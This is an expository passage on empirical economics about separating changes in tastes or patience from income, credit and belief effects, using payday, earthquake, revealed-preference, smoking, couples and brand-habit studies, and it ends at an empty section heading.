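Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) looked for this effect in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*. They randomly assigned 3,821 Americans with household incomes of up to about $40,000 to an online survey that opened either a week before payday or the day after. In the first of their two samples, the only one that made choices about waiting, the before-payday group's median bank balance was 31% lower and its median spending over the past week was 20% lower.

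Each participant did a 12-decision version of the Convex Time Budgets task, dividing $500 between an earlier and a later cheque. The earlier cheque would go out either that day or in four weeks. When it was due to go out that day rather than in four weeks, people surveyed after payday put about $5 less into it, and people surveyed before payday put about $5 more. The $10.60 difference looks like greater present bias before payday.

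The same participants also chose between a shorter survey due within 5 days and a 30-minute survey due within 35 days, and then between similar surveys due within 90 and 120 days. If being short of money made people care less about the future, it should also have made them keener to put off this work. Both groups were readier to put it off when the first deadline was close, which raised their implied discount rate by about 9 percentage points a month. But this increase was an estimated 3 points smaller before payday, and the 95% interval rules out its being more than about 2 points larger. The two groups also made similar choices about risk.

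Carvalho and colleagues therefore attribute the result for money to liquidity constraints, meaning a lack of cash and credit. The before-payday effect appeared among people without a credit card. Among cardholders it was half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. People may also discount work and money differently for reasons unrelated to credit. Everyone in the study knew when the next payment would arrive, so the findings may not apply to people who are poor for years.

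In *Patience Across Payday*, Dykstra (2024) offered 1,229 people a way to bind themselves to a patient choice. Those who decided eight days before payday were 34% more likely to accept than those who decided one day after. This result would be strange if being short of money simply made people value the future less. Dykstra attributes the difference to people's psychological state when they decided.

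People with plenty of credit pose the opposite problem. *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (Dean and Sautmann, 2020) gives an example of two people who each earn 3 now and 3 later, and can borrow and save without interest. One weighs both periods equally and spends 3 in each. The other gives the later period half the weight and spends 4 now and 2 later. Each has arranged their spending so that a little extra money is worth the same to them in either period. If a researcher offers them a choice between a small sum now and a different small sum later, both will take the larger. Their answers depend on the interest rate they face, not on their patience.

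Most households are somewhere in between, able to borrow but at a rising cost. Dean and Sautmann studied 1,013 poor households in Bamako, Mali, for three consecutive weeks. Each week, the head of the household chose between 300 CFA francs (about $0.60) in a week and various amounts that day. On average, the answers implied that money today was worth about 4.7 times as much as money in a week. This ratio fell by about 0.4 for each extra $100 that a household received from sources largely outside its control, such as rent or the repayment of a loan. It rose by almost 0.3 in weeks with an illness, a theft or damage to property.

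Changes in patience could also have caused the changes in income, by leading people to work more or less. In that case, patience should be most strongly linked to income that people can adjust. Dean and Sautmann found almost no link with earnings from work, and the clearest link with income that households could not control.

### Conflicting results after wars and disasters

Disasters destroy property and jobs and also frighten people. *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* notes that after a drought, for example, people may seem impatient because they need food. It adds that a survey cannot separate the effect of losing income from the psychological effects of the shock.

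Researchers disagree on whether violence and natural disasters make people more or less patient. *Violent Conflict and Behavior* (Voors, Nillesen and colleagues, 2012) found higher discount rates, meaning less patience, among people exposed to violence in Burundi. *Extreme Weather Events Impact Risk Tolerance and Time Preferences* (Jaramillo, LaFave and Novak, 2025) found that each additional year of low rainfall in Indonesia made people more likely to be impatient and risk-averse. But *Catastrophes and time preference* (Callen, 2015) found that the 2004 tsunami made a sample of Sri Lankan wage workers more patient. *One-minute earthquake, years of patience* (Méon, Rampaer and Raymaekers) found that earthquakes also increased patience among nearly 20,000 Mexican residents, and that stronger earthquakes had a larger effect.

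These last two studies both tested other explanations. Callen's tests counted against migration, selective exposure to the tsunami and changes in the economic environment. Méon and colleagues' counted against risk aversion, expected income and life expectancy. A shortage of money would also push answers the other way, toward impatience. *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences* (2024), which covers 64 countries, finds that recent disasters make people less patient on average, especially those least resilient to shocks. A lack of money would explain that pattern at least as well as a change in preferences would, and patience could still have risen in some places.

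The timing of a survey may explain some of the disagreement. Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas, in *Evolution of Risk Aversion Over Five Years After a Major Natural Disaster*, found that people directly exposed to the 2004 tsunami were more willing to take risks than others, but the difference was gone a year later. Thamarapani and Rockmore (2020), in *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences*, found strong effects one year after the 2006 Yogyakarta earthquake. These effects differed between men and women and had disappeared within eight years.

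Different measures can also give opposite results for the same people. Adema, Nikolka and colleagues (2021), in *On the Stability of Risk Preferences*, surveyed 303 students in Czechia, India, Mexico and Spain before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The students' average self-rated willingness to take risks fell from 5.98 to 5.59 out of 10. They also decided how much of a possible €100 prize to put into a gamble that would pay either two and a half times the stake or nothing, and this amount rose from about €42 to €48. Adema and colleagues suggest that the self-rating also covers risks to health, while the gamble concerns only money. The study has no comparison group because the pandemic affected everyone.

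### Telling two causes apart by their signs

When the price of coffee rises, more people may want it or frost may have destroyed the crop. Sales can show which happened, because they rise in the first case and fall in the second. Economists call an assumption about the direction of such effects a sign restriction. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong, 2026) applies the idea to patience. Someone who has become less patient and someone who has become poorer may both say that they want money sooner, but the first will spend more now, while the second will spend less, or at least no more.

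An example with two periods shows why. Let β be the discount factor, the weight that a person gives to satisfaction in the later period. She divides her lifetime income between spending now, c₁, and spending later, c₂, so as to maximise

ln c₁ + β ln c₂

At the best division, an extra euro is worth the same in both periods, so 1/c₁ = β/c₂ and c₂ = βc₁. If there is no interest, c₁ and c₂ add up to her lifetime income, which gives

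c₁ = lifetime income / (1 + β)

| | Lifetime income | Discount factor | Spending now | Stated patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0.95 | 51.3 | |
| Less patient | 100 | 0.85 | 54.1 | Falls |
| Poorer | 90 | 0.95 | 46.2 | Falls |
| Less patient and poorer | 90 | 0.85 | 48.6 | Falls |

Only the second row fits a fall in stated patience combined with a rise in spending. In the last row, her patience has fallen, but she spends less because she has also lost income. The test can therefore miss a real change in patience unless researchers compare people whose incomes changed by similar amounts.

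The method has an advantage over only asking people, because it uses the distortion that money causes in their answers instead of assuming there is none. But it requires a survey that records the same people's answers and spending before and after an event, and few surveys do.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

On 6 April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck L'Aquila in central Italy, killing 309 people and displacing 70,000. The Bank of Italy was in the middle of its household survey, which covers about 8,000 households every two years and returns to roughly half of them. This was the second of four waves in which interviewers asked people to imagine that they had won a lottery prize equal to a year's household income, payable in a year. Interviewers then asked what percentage of the prize people would give up to get the rest immediately. Someone who would give up 8% has a stated discount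 factor of 0.92, which was about the average.

Molnar and colleagues studied people who lived where the earthquake was felt but buildings survived, a group they call "shaken but not devastated". They left out people in damaged municipalities, who needed money for repairs and whose stated patience fell more than twice as much. Only damaged municipalities received government reconstruction aid, so that aid cannot explain any extra spending in the group they studied.

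Households with undamaged homes could still have lost money. The region's output fell by 6% in 2009, and prices may have risen near the damage. Molnar and colleagues therefore compared the shaken households with a "spatial control" group, as well as with the rest of Italy. This group was made up of households within 125 kilometres of the epicentre whose municipalities had not shaken. Some municipalities that close did not shake because seismic waves travel unevenly through different kinds of ground. In one area roughly 40 kilometres away, one municipality suffered damage, another shook without damage, and a third recorded no shaking.

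Disposable income moved in parallel in the shaken and spatial control groups. But before the earthquake, 18% of the heads of shaken households had a degree, compared with 7% in the spatial control group, and the shaken households were wealthier. Fixed differences like these do not bias a difference-in-differences estimate, but differing trends would. The shaken municipalities also included Rome, though leaving it out hardly changed the estimated fall in patience.

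Molnar and colleagues excluded households that had been living hand to mouth, about 28% of the sample, from their analysis of spending. People without savings can't spend more, however impatient they become, so their spending wouldn't show a fall in patience. The analysis was also limited to households whose head was aged 25 to 70.

The shaken group's stated discount factor fell by about 5.5 percentage points relative to the rest of Italy and 6.4 points relative to the spatial control group. On the lottery question, the share of the prize they gave up rose from about 8% to about 14%. Their spending on nondurable goods and services, such as food and meals out, rose relative to the rest of Italy.

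| Comparison group | Rise in yearly spending | Rise after adjusting for income |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of Italy | €1,413 | €2,108 |
| Spatial control | €1,695 | €2,302 |

The €2,108 is 11% of average spending before the earthquake, or about €175 a month. Adjusting for income is risky when the earthquake may have changed income, because income is then a mediator. This matters less here because spending also rose without the adjustment, and income changed by similar amounts in the shaken and spatial control groups.

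The evidence on spending is weaker than the evidence on stated patience. Because the earthquake shook only a small number of municipalities, ordinary standard errors can make the results look too precise. Molnar and colleagues therefore also used randomisation inference, in which researchers repeatedly assign the label "shaken" to municipalities at random and count how often an effect at least as large appears. This happened about 1% of the time for stated patience, but 41% of the time for spending when the comparison was with the spatial control group. The sign test depends on both results, and by this check the rise in spending could easily be due to chance.

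People interviewed within weeks of the earthquake already gave less patient answers than those interviewed just before it, and the shaken group still gave less patient answers in 2011 and 2013. The estimate was similar in 2020, but by then only 17 shaken households remained in the sample. The shaken households' spending stayed higher for about three years. By the seventh year the difference in spending was no longer statistically significant, but the households were still saving less. Molnar and colleagues estimate that they fell by 2.6 percentile points in the national distribution of liquid wealth, from a starting point of about the 57th percentile.

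### Direction, size and a third kind of shock

Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies the direction of a change in patience but not its size. The size depends heavily on the model. In the two-period example, a person whose discount factor, β, starts at 0.95 would have to drop to about 0.76 to spend 11% more. If she planned over an endless future, she would spend a share 1 − β of her lifetime wealth each year. Raising that share by 11%, from 0.05 to 0.0555, would only require β to fall from 0.95 to 0.9445.

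The sign test also assumes only two kinds of shock, but a temporary need is a third. Suppose the woman in the two-period example falls ill, and spending now becomes 12% more valuable to her. She maximises 1.12 ln c₁ + 0.95 ln c₂, so she spends 100 × 1.12/(1.12 + 0.95) = 54.1 now. This is as much as in the "less patient" row, although her discount factor is still 0.95. If asked, she would also say she'd give up more of a prize payable in a year to have the money at once.

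Dean and Sautmann found that households in Mali gave less patient answers in weeks when they spent more, mainly on emergencies, food and other necessities. They call such events preference shocks because they make spending more valuable to the household. But a family that pays to treat a sick child may have the same tastes as before, even though its circumstances have changed.

Molnar and colleagues checked for some of these needs. The raw data showed no rise in major repairs and no sign that households had taken in relatives. Spending also rose among households more than 15 kilometres from any damage. But the shaken group's rating of their own health fell by about as much as it normally does over ten years of ageing, so medicines, taxis and help at home could account for part of the extra spending. The survey lacks the detailed spending categories needed to check this.

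A lasting need is less of a problem for their argument. If spending is worth 12% more both now and later, the two changes cancel, and the woman divides her income as before. Needs could explain the impatient answers of 2011 and 2013 only if people felt both times that this year's needs were greater than next year's. That could happen if new problems kept arising and people expected each to pass, but it is a less natural explanation than a single repair bill in 2009.

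The survey asked only about receiving money today or in a year. Interviewers could have distinguished a temporary need for money from a general loss of patience by also asking about two future dates. Someone with a temporary need should pay more than before to receive money today instead of in a year, but no more than before to receive it in five years instead of six. Someone who has become less patient in general should pay more in both cases.

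The test also depends on how people answer hypothetical questions. In Dean and Sautmann's model, the answers of people who can borrow and save freely follow the interest rate, however patient they are. Molnar and colleagues therefore need households to plan their spending as economic theory predicts but answer the lottery question without thinking of the interest rate. Dean and Sautmann accept that people may consider hypothetical questions in isolation like this, but they also cite evidence that changes in inflation affect the answers, which suggests that the isolation is incomplete.

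### Beliefs, risk attitudes and stress

People who expect to be richer later may also want money sooner and spend more now. After the earthquake, the shaken and unshaken households had almost identical expectations about their incomes. The survey did not cover income expectations before the earthquake, so it cannot show whether the shaken group's had risen from a lower level.

Fear of another earthquake could also make saving seem pointless. Molnar and colleagues reply that people who feared one should have bought more insurance, but only about 12% of the shaken households had home insurance, with no sign of an increase. This is weak evidence about what people believed because, as they note, the Italian state often rebuilds private homes, which gives owners less reason to insure. Their stronger reply is that people who feel uncertain about the future usually save more as a precaution, and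 these households saved less.

The same argument applies to risk attitudes. Risk aversion did rise in the shaken group, which could have lowered stated patience, as the square-root example showed. But it returned to its earlier level within two waves, while saving stayed low for seven years. Molnar and colleagues also corrected the stated discount factors for risk aversion, which made the fall in patience smaller but did not eliminate it. The correction relies partly on a lottery question that was included only in the 2010 wave, so they had to use it to estimate risk aversion in the other waves.

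Molnar and colleagues think the most likely cause is stress. Haushofer and Fehr (2014) review evidence that poverty causes stress, which may lead to short-sighted choices, and an earthquake at night could have a similar effect. News of the trial of officials and the slow rebuilding of the city kept reminding people of the earthquake. Stated patience fell most among people over 70 and those who had already been in poor health, who are more vulnerable to stress. The analysis of spending does not include the people over 70, but stated patience also fell among the younger households in that analysis.

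It is debatable whether an effect of stress counts as a change of taste. In Schildberg-Hörisch's framework, stress moves preferences temporarily around a stable mean. If the stress lasts for years, a survey every two years cannot show whether the mean has moved or whether people's preferences would return to the old mean once they felt safe.

The old and the ill also have the most reason to fear that they will die soon, and this is the hardest rival explanation to exclude. In the standard model of saving, the chance of surviving to next year multiplies the discount factor, so we can infer only their product from people's choices. Suppose the chance of surviving is 0.99 and the discount factor is 0.96, which gives a product of about 0.95. The product would fall to about 0.90 if the person came to believe that the chance of surviving was 0.94, or if the discount factor fell to 0.91. Either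 change would lower stated patience and raise spending, so the sign restriction cannot distinguish between them.

Molnar and colleagues reply that if survival beliefs explained the whole fall of about five points, a 40-year-old who could expect to live another 42 years would have to expect only 21. They call this unrealistic, and as an explanation of the whole effect it probably is. But they also cite research by Armin Falk and colleagues in which a subjective life expectancy ten years shorter is associated with a discount factor five points lower. If that link is causal, expecting to live ten fewer years could produce the same fall, and this is more plausible for people who rated their health as if they had aged ten years.

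Molnar and colleagues concede that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate because both affect observed choices. Their calculation relies on official life tables, which record how long people live, not how long they expect to live. If interviewers had asked people before and after the earthquake what chance they had of being alive in ten years, as Manski proposed for expectations generally, researchers could have estimated how much of the fall in patience came from fear of an early death.

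## Testing whether prices explain a change in purchases

The L'Aquila study needed people's answers as well as their spending. When prices have changed, economists can instead use only a record of prices and purchases. They check whether a household with one fixed ranking could have made all the recorded purchases at the prices at the time.

### Choices that contradict each other

Suppose a household spends its fruit budget on apples and pears. In the first year apples cost £1 a kilo and pears £2, and the household buys one kilo of apples and two of pears (basket A). In the second year the prices swap, and it buys two kilos of apples and one of pears (basket B).

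| Prices (apples, pears) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Household buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1, £2 | £5 | £4 | A |
| £2, £1 | £4 | £5 | B |

In the first year the household could have bought B and had £1 left for another kilo of apples. It bought A instead, so A is "directly revealed preferred" to B. In the second year it could have had A with £1 to spare, and it bought B. If the household always values more fruit, the first choice puts A above B and the second puts B above A. No fixed utility function can do both. (Without the assumption that more is better, a household that didn't care what it ate would fit any record at all.)

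Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, describe the general test in three steps:

1. For each pair of occasions t and s, work out whether the basket bought at t cost at least as much as the basket bought at s would have cost at the same prices, or pₜ·qₜ ≥ pₜ·qₛ. If it did, the first basket is directly revealed preferred to the second.
2. Join these comparisons into chains. If A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, then A also ranks above C.
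3. Look for a basket that a chain ranks above another, although the household could have had it for less on the day it bought the other one.

Data with no such contradiction satisfy the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem showing that a household's purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they all fit a single utility function that assigns higher utility to larger quantities of goods. The researcher therefore doesn't have to guess a formula for the household's tastes.

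A household that fails the test can't have been following a single stable ranking without mistakes. Its tastes may have changed, but it may also have shopped carelessly, or two people with different tastes may have taken turns to shop. *GARP-EFM* (2026) applies the test to an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment choices, and only 20 of them passed. Few people's tastes can have changed much during the experiment, so most of the failures probably had another cause.

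The size of a contradiction helps researchers judge how seriously to take it. Afriat suggested measuring how much of its budget a household appears to waste. In the fruit example, the household appears to waste £1 of its £5, or 20%, which is hard to explain by rounding. When researchers suspect errors in the recorded quantities, they can find the smallest corrections that would let the data pass the test and ask whether errors of that size are likely.

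### Why passing proves little

A growing income can make the test impossible to fail. Suppose the household has £12 for fruit in the second year instead of £5. If it spends everything on apples, it gets six kilos, which would have cost £6 in the first year, more than it could afford then. Any other way of spending the £12 would also have been unaffordable in the first year, so nothing the household buys in the second year can contradict its first choice, however much its tastes have changed.

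Small changes in relative prices cause a similar problem. If the price of pears rises by 5% and the price of apples stays the same, a rise in income of just over 5% rules out any contradiction. Without that rise in income, a contradiction is possible, but the apparent waste would be tiny.

Researchers therefore ask how often a record would pass if the household had no stable ranking. The usual benchmark, which Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987, is a shopper who splits the budget at random. With £5 in both years of the fruit example, this shopper fails only by spending more than two-thirds of the money on the more expensive fruit each year. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so a random shopper passes 89% of the time. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed subtracting this figure from the share of real households that pass. If 92% pass, the theory scores only three percentage points.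 Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, applied Selten's measure to a consumer panel and concluded that it can radically change how well the theory seems to perform.

Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that the test gets easier to pass as the number of goods grows, even though more goods create more ways to be inconsistent. In their illustration, 82% of all possible pairs of choices pass with two goods and about 95% with three. For a fixed number of shopping occasions, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added, provided that relative prices keep differing. A household can fail only if it concentrates its spending on particular goods, as our household did on the more expensive fruit, and most ways of dividing a budget among hundreds of products spread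 it too thinly for that. A supermarket's scanner data may therefore appear to show stable tastes merely because the supermarket sells many products.

Comparisons between groups can also mislead. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) points out that consumers in scanner data face different budgets, so the test is more likely to detect inconsistent choices by some of them than by others. If pensioners pass more often than students, pensioners may have steadier tastes, or their incomes and the prices they faced may have given them fewer chances to fail.

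Random shopping is also an odd way to represent changing tastes. Suppose the household starts to like pears less in the same year that their price rises. It buys fewer pears, as it would have done with its old tastes, and passes the test. The test detects a change in tastes only when the change shifts purchases in the opposite direction to the effect of prices, or further than any fixed preference ranking allows.

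### The smallest change in taste that fits

When a record fails, the next question is how much tastes would have to change to explain it. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, answer this for one good at a time. In their model, a consumer's utility in year t is

u = v(q) + αₜ × q₁

Here q is the whole basket, q₁ is the quantity of the good whose appeal may have changed, and v is a base utility function that stays fixed. The number αₜ is the extra value of each unit of that good in year t, and is negative if the consumer likes the good less than before. Utility has no natural unit, so Adams and colleagues divide αₜ by λₜ, the value to the consumer of one more pound. The result is the change in what the consumer would pay for one more unit. Subtracting this change from the shop price gives a "virtual price", at which someone with the old tastes would have bought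 the same basket.

In the fruit example, suppose that in the second year the household would pay £1.10 more for a kilo of apples than it would have with its old tastes. The virtual price of apples is then £0.90 instead of £2. At virtual prices, A costs £2.90 and B, which the household bought, costs £2.80. Because B is now the cheaper basket, buying it no longer shows that the household prefers B to A, so the contradiction disappears. An increase of £1 or less in the amount it would pay would leave the contradiction in place.

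The same purchases also fit a household that now likes pears less. If it would pay £1.10 less for a kilo than before, pears have a virtual price of £2.10, and B is again the cheaper basket, at £6.10 against £6.20. The researcher can't tell from the receipts which fruit changed in appeal, and so has to decide that beforehand.

Adams and colleagues also prove that if the quantity of the chosen good is different in every period, the model can fit any record of prices and purchases with some series of taste changes for that good alone. A good fit is therefore no evidence that tastes changed. The smallest taste change that fits is more useful, because it is zero when prices and budgets can explain all the purchases.

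The procedure sets α to zero in the first year and minimises the sum of the squared α's in the other years, so it finds the smallest change in utility rather than in pounds. For apples it would give an increase of £2, although £1.10 is enough to explain the purchases. The true change may also be larger than any minimum, since tastes can change in ways that purchases do not reveal.

### British smokers, 1980–2000

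Adams and colleagues applied the method to tobacco, whose price in Britain rose much faster than the prices of other everyday goods between 1980 and 2000. They wanted to know how much of the fall in smoking this explained. They used data from every second year of the Family Expenditure Survey, which recorded the spending of about 7,000 households a year. They skipped years partly to give habits time to weaken. They followed people who were 25 to 35 in 1980 and divided them into those who had left school by 15, then the minimum school-leaving age, and those who had stayed longer.

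The survey interviewed different households each year, so no household's purchases could be followed over time. Adams and colleagues instead followed percentiles of tobacco spending within each education group, treating the 55th, 65th and 75th as a light, a moderate and a heavy smoker. To keep rising incomes from hiding contradictions, they estimated what each group would have bought each year with just enough money to afford its previous basket. The table gives the estimated share of each budget spent on tobacco.

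| | Left school by 15: 1980 | 2000 | Stayed longer: 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smoker | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate smoker | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy smoker | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

These are shares of spending, so with tobacco getting dearer, the quantities fell by more than the shares did.

The rise in price could not explain the whole fall in tobacco purchases in any of the six groups. Explaining the rest required some loss of taste for tobacco in every group, and generally a larger loss in the more educated groups. The difference by education was statistically significant for light and moderate smokers but not for heavy ones. For the less educated heavy smokers, the estimated change in taste was not distinguishable from zero in several of the years. Adams and colleagues do not calculate what percentage of the fall was due to price and what percentage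 to taste, and the minimum change in taste would be a poor basis for doing so.

People often smoke and drink together, so Adams and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for light and heavy drinkers. Willingness to pay for tobacco still typically changed less among the less educated, and it hardly changed among heavy smokers who drank heavily, whatever their education. The paper is inconsistent about which educational differences were significant. In the results section, the only significant difference is among moderate smokers who drank little, but in the conclusion there is one in every group except heavy smokers who drank heavily.

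Treating a percentile as a person requires assuming that changing tastes never alter the order of smokers within an education group, but quitting can easily alter it. Suppose that, out of 100 people, ten of the heaviest smokers quit after a health scare and nobody else changes. Lighter smokers move up the ranking, so the person now at the 75th percentile always smoked less than the person who used to be there. A researcher using this method would conclude that the typical heavy smoker's taste for tobacco had weakened, even though only a few people had quit and the rest smoked as before. Adams and colleagues call the assumption "strong but not incredible". They chose people old enough to have decided whether to smoke, which addresses people starting to smoke but not people quitting.

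### What a "taste change" contains

This method counts anything that changes purchases, other than recorded prices and budgets, as taste. For tobacco, that includes much new information. In surveys that Adams and colleagues cite, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose between 1984 and 1996, from 45% to 83% among the more educated and from 40% to 72% among the less educated. Someone who enjoys a cigarette as much as ever but now expects it to shorten her life will pay less for it, although only her beliefs have changed. Adams and colleagues think the surveys suggest a link between information and their estimates, but they leave a formal test for later.

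Changes in quality can also look like changes in taste. If manufacturers made cigarettes weaker and the price index didn't account for it, smokers with unchanged tastes would seem to like tobacco less. A ban on smoking at work can have the same effect, because it makes cigarettes less convenient without changing their shop price. Advertising that raises willingness to pay also counts as a change in taste, however it works. In surveys, people may have reported less of their smoking as it became less respectable.

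A measure that mixes changes in beliefs with changes in tastes is good enough for some purposes. Adams and colleagues compare a successful health campaign to a "taste-tax" because it reduces purchases as a higher price would. A health minister who wants fewer people to smoke may not care whether the campaign works through beliefs or tastes. But to learn whether people came to value smoking itself less, a researcher would also need a record of what the same smokers believed about its risks each year.

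### Singles and couples

Economists who study how couples divide their money often assume that people have the same preferences in a couple as they had when single. *It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026) tests this assumption with purchase records. The assumption is hard to test because surveys usually record what a couple bought but not who consumed it, so researchers can't compare a wife's consumption directly with a single woman's.

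Hubner's solution is to match each couple with a single man and a single woman, and test whether two people with the singles' preferences could have made the couple's purchases. Suppose the single man's choices show that he prefers basket A to C, and the single woman's show that she prefers B to C. A couple with these preferences would not buy C if it could afford both A and B, because he could have A and she could have B.

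With three goods and three periods, single people's purchases can form 64 patterns of revealed preference and couples' purchases can form 512. This gives 64 × 64 × 512, or 2,097,152, combinations of a single man, a single woman and a couple. Only 2,996 are possible if the spouses have the same preferences as the single man and woman. The test checks whether some mixture of those 2,996 combinations could produce the observed frequencies of each pattern among single men, single women and couples. If no mixture comes close enough, the test rejects stable preferences.

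Hubner used household panels from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain and left out households with children. The Dutch panel provided one set of three years. For Russia and Spain, Hubner tried ten sets of three periods each, many of which overlap.

| Panel | Goods | Couples | Singles | Sets with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Clothing, food and drink, recreation | 605 | 463 | 1 of 1 |
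| Russia | Dairy, bread, meat | 252–328 | 212–308 | 2 of 10 |
| Spain | Clothing, eating out, other nondurables | 93–154 | 4–15 | 4 of 10 |

Hubner concludes that all three panels provide evidence against stable preferences, but only the Dutch result is clear. The Spanish comparisons rest on at most 15 single people, too few to estimate how common each of 64 patterns is, and Hubner acknowledges that missing patterns could produce the rejections. In most of the Russian sets, the test did not reject stable preferences at the 5% level. Preferences for food may be stable, or prices may have changed too little over consecutive years for the test to detect a difference.

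A rejection may also result from the model's assumptions about sharing. The main version assumes that each person cares only about their own consumption and that nothing a couple buys serves both of them. Hubner gives the example of a couple who drive to work together, and so spend less on petrol and more on other things than two single people would. This could look like a change in preferences. Sharing could also affect the goods in the Dutch test, since much of the pleasure of a day out depends on the company.

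Hubner therefore ran another version of the test with goods that couples obviously share, such as housing, transport and energy. This version uses earlier estimates of how much couples save by sharing, and assumes that every couple saves the same proportion. The Dutch p-value rose to 0.074, while the test now rejected at the 5% level in seven of the ten Russian sets. When Hubner also allowed tastes to affect households' total spending on these goods, the test rejected in only about a quarter of the Dutch subsamples, compared with more than half for the private goods. These subsamples were small, so a failure to reject is only weak evidence for the hypothesis being tested.

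The test also relies on separability, the assumption that people's ranking of the three goods does not depend on what else they consume. For example, a couple may cook at home more because cooking for two is hardly more work than cooking for one. They may then care less about eating out compared with new clothes, although each of them values good food and company as much as before. The model also assumes that preferences stay the same across the three periods. The purchases of 83 of the 463 Dutch singles fit no stable ranking, so even the data on singles contain errors or changes in preferences.

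Even if all these assumptions held, a rejection would not show that living with a partner changes anyone's preferences. Hubner tests whether single people and people in couples have the same mix of preferences, but does not follow anyone from being single to living with a partner. If people who love going out are more likely to stay single, the two groups will differ even if nobody's preferences have changed. To separate this from an effect of the relationship, researchers would need records of what the same people bought before and after they moved in together, including which partner consumed what.

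## Telling habit from lasting differences between people

Someone who bought a brand last month is more likely to buy it this month than someone who didn't. Buying it may have changed her, or she may have liked it all along. Records that follow the same people over time still leave open which explanation is right.

Suppose 100 fans of a certain coffee each buy it with a probability of 0.9 every month, and 100 other people each buy it with a probability of 0.1, whatever they bought before. On average, 90 fans and 10 others buy it in the first month. In the second, 81 of those fans and one of those others buy it again, so 82% of the first month's buyers return. Only 18% of the people who didn't buy it in the first month buy it in the second. This gap comes entirely from the lasting difference between the two groups, because nobody has a habit. If the company gave everyone a free packet to create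 a habit, later sales wouldn't change.

Identical people with a strong habit could produce the same figures if each bought with a probability of 0.82 after buying and 0.18 after not buying. Data from a third month can distinguish the two cases. The table shows the chance of buying in that month for people who bought in only one of the first two months.

| First two months | Lasting differences only | Habit only |
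|---|---|---|
| Bought, then didn't | 50% | 18% |
| Didn't, then bought | 50% | 82% |

Suppose each person bought a product in just one of two months. If people differ in how much they like the product but have no habits, which month they bought it in doesn't help predict whether they will buy it next month, because both fans and others are as likely to buy only in the first month as only in the second. If buying is habit-forming, those who bought in the second month are more likely to buy again.

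### True and spurious state dependence

Economists call an effect of past choices on present ones state dependence, and unmeasured differences between people heterogeneity. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, uses the term "spurious state dependence" for cases like the coffee fans, where heterogeneity makes past choices look like a cause. Heckman explains the difference with urns. Each month, a person draws a ball from her own urn, buys the product if the ball is red, and puts the ball back. If everyone's urn has the same contents, past purchases predict nothing. They do predict later ones in three other cases:

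- The urns hold different mixes of red and black balls, which never change. These are lasting differences.
- Everyone starts with the same mix, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls to the urn. This is true state dependence.
- Everyone starts with the same mix, and some of the balls are replaced at random each month, whatever the person drew. Here people change for reasons unrelated to their purchases.

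The three-month test fails in the last case. Someone who works night shifts for half a year may buy coffee throughout and then stop. Her latest purchase predicts the next one better than an older purchase does, just as it would with a habit, but a free packet would not have changed her later purchases.

True state dependence can also arise without a change of taste. Heckman's definition covers any event that alters later "preferences, prices, or constraints". A woman who takes a job gains experience that can raise her wage, so she may work more in later years even if she values free time as much as before. Heckman found that earlier employment affected the current employment of married women past their childbearing years, but had only a weak effect among younger wives. Estimates that accounted poorly for unmeasured differences between women greatly overstated the effect. These differences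 also tended to fade with time, as in the third kind of urn, whereas earlier researchers had assumed that they were partly permanent.

### What a model of purchases has to assume

The simplest check for habit is to regress this month's purchase on last month's. In the coffee example, the estimated effect is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, although the true effect is zero. Heckman's remedy is to give each person their own intercept, or baseline rate of buying. This works with long records. With only three months per person, the estimate is −0.5, which wrongly suggests that people get tired of the coffee. This happens because the same few purchases determine both the baseline and the estimated effect. A purchase in the middle month counts as a rise from the first month and makes a fall in the third more likely.

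Researchers with short records therefore often estimate how tastes vary across the population instead of estimating a baseline for each person. To do so, they have to assume something about the shape of that variation. If they assume a single bell curve but tastes fall into two clusters, as in the coffee example, they may mistake the differences that the curve misses for habit.

They also need an assumption about how each record begins, which economists call the initial-conditions problem. In the coffee example, 90% of the first month's buyers are fans. A researcher who treats that first purchase as unrelated to taste will attribute some of the fans' later purchases to habit. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2020), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that common shortcuts can distort the estimated effect by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long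 records. They instead estimate each household's unseen earlier state along with everything else, assuming that prices and choices had already settled into a steady pattern. That assumption is plausible for an established product like margarine, but less so for an app released last year.

Researchers cannot avoid these assumptions. In *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs*, Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) prove that choice records alone can never rule out zero state dependence, meaning that past choices have no effect on current ones. Someone who bought one brand for three months and another for the next three may have formed two habits, or her tastes may have changed once for a reason unrelated to her purchases. With added assumptions, including that people's responses follow a stable pattern over time, Kong and colleagues estimate that habitual brand loyalty accounts for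 between 10.8% and 72.2% of choices across the groceries they studied. Models that give a single precise figure get much of that precision from stronger assumptions.

### Groceries and hurricanes

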